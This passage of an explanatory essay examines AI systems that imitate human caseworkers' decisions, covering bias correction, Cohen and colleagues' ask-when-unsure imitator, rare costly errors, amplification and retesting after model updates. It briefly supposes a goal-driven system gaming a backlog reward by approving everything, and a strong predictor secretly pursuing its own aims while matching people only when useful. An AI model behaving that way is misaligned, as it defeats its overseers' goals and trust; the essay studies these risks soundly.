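- The sample is large, and the decisions are independent. If 40 caseworkers decide ten claims each, the likeness between one person's decisions raises the standard error without the imitator from 2.3 to about 2.9 points.

Hullman and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate from a single sample. At 80% agreement, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the true gap could be from about 0 to 8 points.

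An office can also overfit its estimate of the bias. It might want a separate correction for each of 20 types of claim, since the digital-twin and Pew studies found larger errors for some groups than for others. But with 20 claims of each type, each correction would have a standard error of about 10 points and would mostly reflect which claims happened to be in the sample. A safer method is to use a few broad types, estimate each correction on one part of the human data and apply it to the rest, then swap the parts. If the two estimates of a correction differ a lot, the office doesn't have enough data for it.

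A researcher who has enough human decisions to measure the bias may not need the imitator. Here the human decisions give an approval rate of 69%, with a 90% interval from about 65% to 73%. That is enough if the office only wants to know whether caseworkers approve more than 60% of claims. If it needs a narrower interval, it should compare the cost of 145 more human decisions with the cost of building and checking an imitator. The human decisions often cost less, but not where each human answer is very expensive, as in a trial of a health programme.

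The correction fixes only the average, whatever λ is. It doesn't show which claims the imitator wrongly approved, so it doesn't help a claimant whose case the imitator decides.

### The safety case for imitation

Imitation appeals to some researchers because a system that pursues a goal may find a way to reach it that nobody wanted. If the office rewarded a system for reducing its backlog, the system might approve everything. A system trained to imitate the caseworkers wouldn't do this, because they don't approve everything themselves.

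Yudkowsky gives two reasons for Christiano's proposal to have an AI do what a reference human would do. The first is that this target is much easier to define with current supervised learning than good behaviour in general. The second is that the proposal may remove harmful goal-driven behaviour that the human would clearly never show.

A match is never perfect, however, so the argument needs some way to handle what the imitator hasn't learned. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks the person when it is unsure:

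1. Keep a list of policies that the person might be following, each with a probability based on the person's decisions so far.
2. Keep only the most probable policies.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. Use whatever probability remains to ask the person, who then decides.

Suppose three policies for caseworker 8 remain, and they approve a claim with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any of them gives each action, so it approves with probability 0.65, refers with probability 0.20 and asks caseworker 8 with the remaining probability of 0.15.

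If caseworker 8's true policy is among the three, the imitator acting alone never takes an action more often than caseworker 8 would. Including the times it asks, an action that caseworker 8 takes with probability p happens with probability at most p(1 + 0.15). An action caseworker 8 would take once in a million decisions therefore happens at most 1.15 times in a million. These factors multiply over many decisions, so asking has to become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

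In a small simulation, the imitator recommends restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The proven limits are far weaker than this. With two actions, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for the true policy, and a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for keeping policies on the list, the formula would allow the imitator to ask the person every time for about 5 × 10¹⁹ decisions. The proof also requires the person's true policy to be on the list from the start, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings.

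### Rare and costly mistakes

The usual score, negative log-likelihood, barely penalizes an imitator for giving a small probability to an action people never take. Suppose that on every claim an imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to something no caseworker would do, such as approving an obvious forgery. This raises its score by only about 0.001 per claim, but over 10,000 claims it would make about ten such mistakes. Testing doesn't easily rule them out either. If the office saw none in 10,000 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

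Cohen and colleagues address this by measuring the difference in the other direction. Ordinary training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to the imitator, which mainly penalises failing to do what people do. Their theorem limits the divergence from the imitator to people, which is infinite if the imitator ever does something that people never do. They argue that this second divergence matters more when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad. People keep the worst outcomes very unlikely, so a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

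A builder can approximate this method by training several imitators and calling a person whenever the imitators disagree. This would catch many unusual claims. But imitators that start from the same language model may share its errors and give the same wrong answer, so nobody gets called. For the costliest decisions, the office should have a fixed rule that sends the claim to a person, however confident the imitators are.

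### Different processes inside

To predict people well, a system may need inner processes quite unlike a person's. Dawes recalls that psychologists called this *paramorphic*. A weighted sum can reproduce a judge's ratings even though the judge isn't computing one.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent example, chess models that learned to predict human moves from the text of past games alone, without being given the board or the rules. Inside one model, the researchers found patterns that reflected which side was ahead and who was playing. The researchers had not trained it to identify either, but both help to predict the next move.

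Comparing decisions can't rule out the safety concern that a very good predictor of people might also learn to plan, or develop aims of its own. Such a system's decisions would still match people's for as long as matching served those aims.

An unfamiliar process isn't dangerous in itself, though. Goldberg's formulas were nothing like a psychologist's mind, but they could only add up 11 numbers. The worry is much more serious for a large model that can write programs and act online than for a small one that outputs a probability of approval. The office can reduce the risk by choosing the smallest model that meets its criterion and limiting it to approving or referring claims. A general-purpose assistant that imitates people can't be restricted so simply, and for that case the objection remains largely unanswered.

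### The limit at human ability

If an imitator matches a group exactly, its performance is the average of theirs, so it can't be better than the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for people who all face the same situations and contribute equally to the training data. People who want AI to do what no human can may therefore abandon pure imitation for something less safe.

One way past the limit is to lower the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are. Near zero, the model always picks its most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote of the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model did no better than its players, which the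 researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of gain requires people's errors to be uncorrelated and the new cases to be of a kind that the training data covers. Always giving the majority's answer raises the accuracy on a claim from 70% to 100% if 28 of 40 caseworkers decide it correctly, but lowers it from 30% to zero if 28 of them make the same mistake. A system that always gives the majority's answer also matches people less closely, since no real player or caseworker is that consistent.

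Christiano proposes amplification as a way past the limit. Yudkowsky describes imitation as the base case of larger proposals in which AI systems repeatedly imitate a human working with AI. For example, a caseworker might have ten copies of the imitator each read part of a very long file. The builder trains a new imitator on this team's decisions, gives the caseworker copies of it, and repeats the process.

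Each round can add ability, but the safety argument gets weaker because the system is now copying a team made up mostly of AI. Small failures may also build up. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, ten rounds would have a nearly 10% chance of introducing at least one. The builder would have to compare the imitator with the team in every round, on tasks that a person alone may no longer be able to judge.

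A matched system's limited ability is no drawback for a benefits office, which wants the decisions its caseworkers would make. Such a system can still affect many people, however. The program at St George's was no better than the panel at choosing students, but it screened every applicant.

### Testing again after a change

A match applies only to one version of the imitator, one task and one group of people. Builders are most likely to forget that it depends on the version, because a supplier can replace the underlying language model with a newer one that is better at almost every other task.

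Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested three successive releases of Llama, each with 70 billion parameters. They gave a model one real person's answers to a questionnaire and had it fill in a different questionnaire as that person. After doing this for 40 people, they calculated the correlation between the two questionnaires and compared it with the correlation among 2,058 real respondents. They repeated this for 14 pairs of questionnaires:

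| Release | Correlation with the human pattern | Right direction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 13 of 14 | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.696 | 13 of 14 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.649 | 10 of 14 | 0.403 |

(Higher is better in the first two columns of figures, and lower is better in the last.)

In their summary, Lee and Wang say the newest release did worst on two of the three headline measures, and in these figures it is last of the three Llamas on all three. They acknowledge that the ranking is uncertain with only 14 pairs. Another model got the direction right for 71% of these 14 pairs but 83% of a larger set of 139. The study therefore shows that a builder can't assume a newer release will be at least as good, but not that Llama got worse at simulating people.

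Smaller changes can matter too. Raising the temperature by 0.2 from the default increased the average error in all three models that Lee and Wang tested this way. Swapping which questionnaire a model receives answers to and which it fills in can reverse a result. With questionnaires on empathy and conscientiousness, one model's simulated correlation was 0.63 in one direction and −0.41 in the other. Among real people, the order makes no difference to the correlation. For the office, a redesigned form or a new field in the file is therefore a reason to test again, especially if the imitator relied on a shortcut that the change removes.

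New rules, a new manager or a few retirements can also change how the office decides, while the imitator keeps deciding as the caseworkers did when the office recorded their decisions. If the imitator takes over every claim, the office will have no new human decisions to compare with the imitator's.

The office can prevent this by sending a random 400 of each year's 10,000 claims to caseworkers, who decide them without seeing the imitator's decision. It can also use these 400 decisions to correct the estimated approval rate and check whether the match is getting worse. At 80% agreement, however, the gap between the imitator and the caseworkers would have to change by about 6 points from one year to the next before the office could tell the change from chance.

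After a planned change, such as a new model or a new rule, the office should repeat the final test with the original criterion rather than wait for the yearly sample. Until the changed system passes, it shouldn't decide any real claims, and the office should keep the old version running or let caseworkers decide. If the rules have changed, only caseworkers can decide in the meantime, because the old version no longer matches anyone's decisions.
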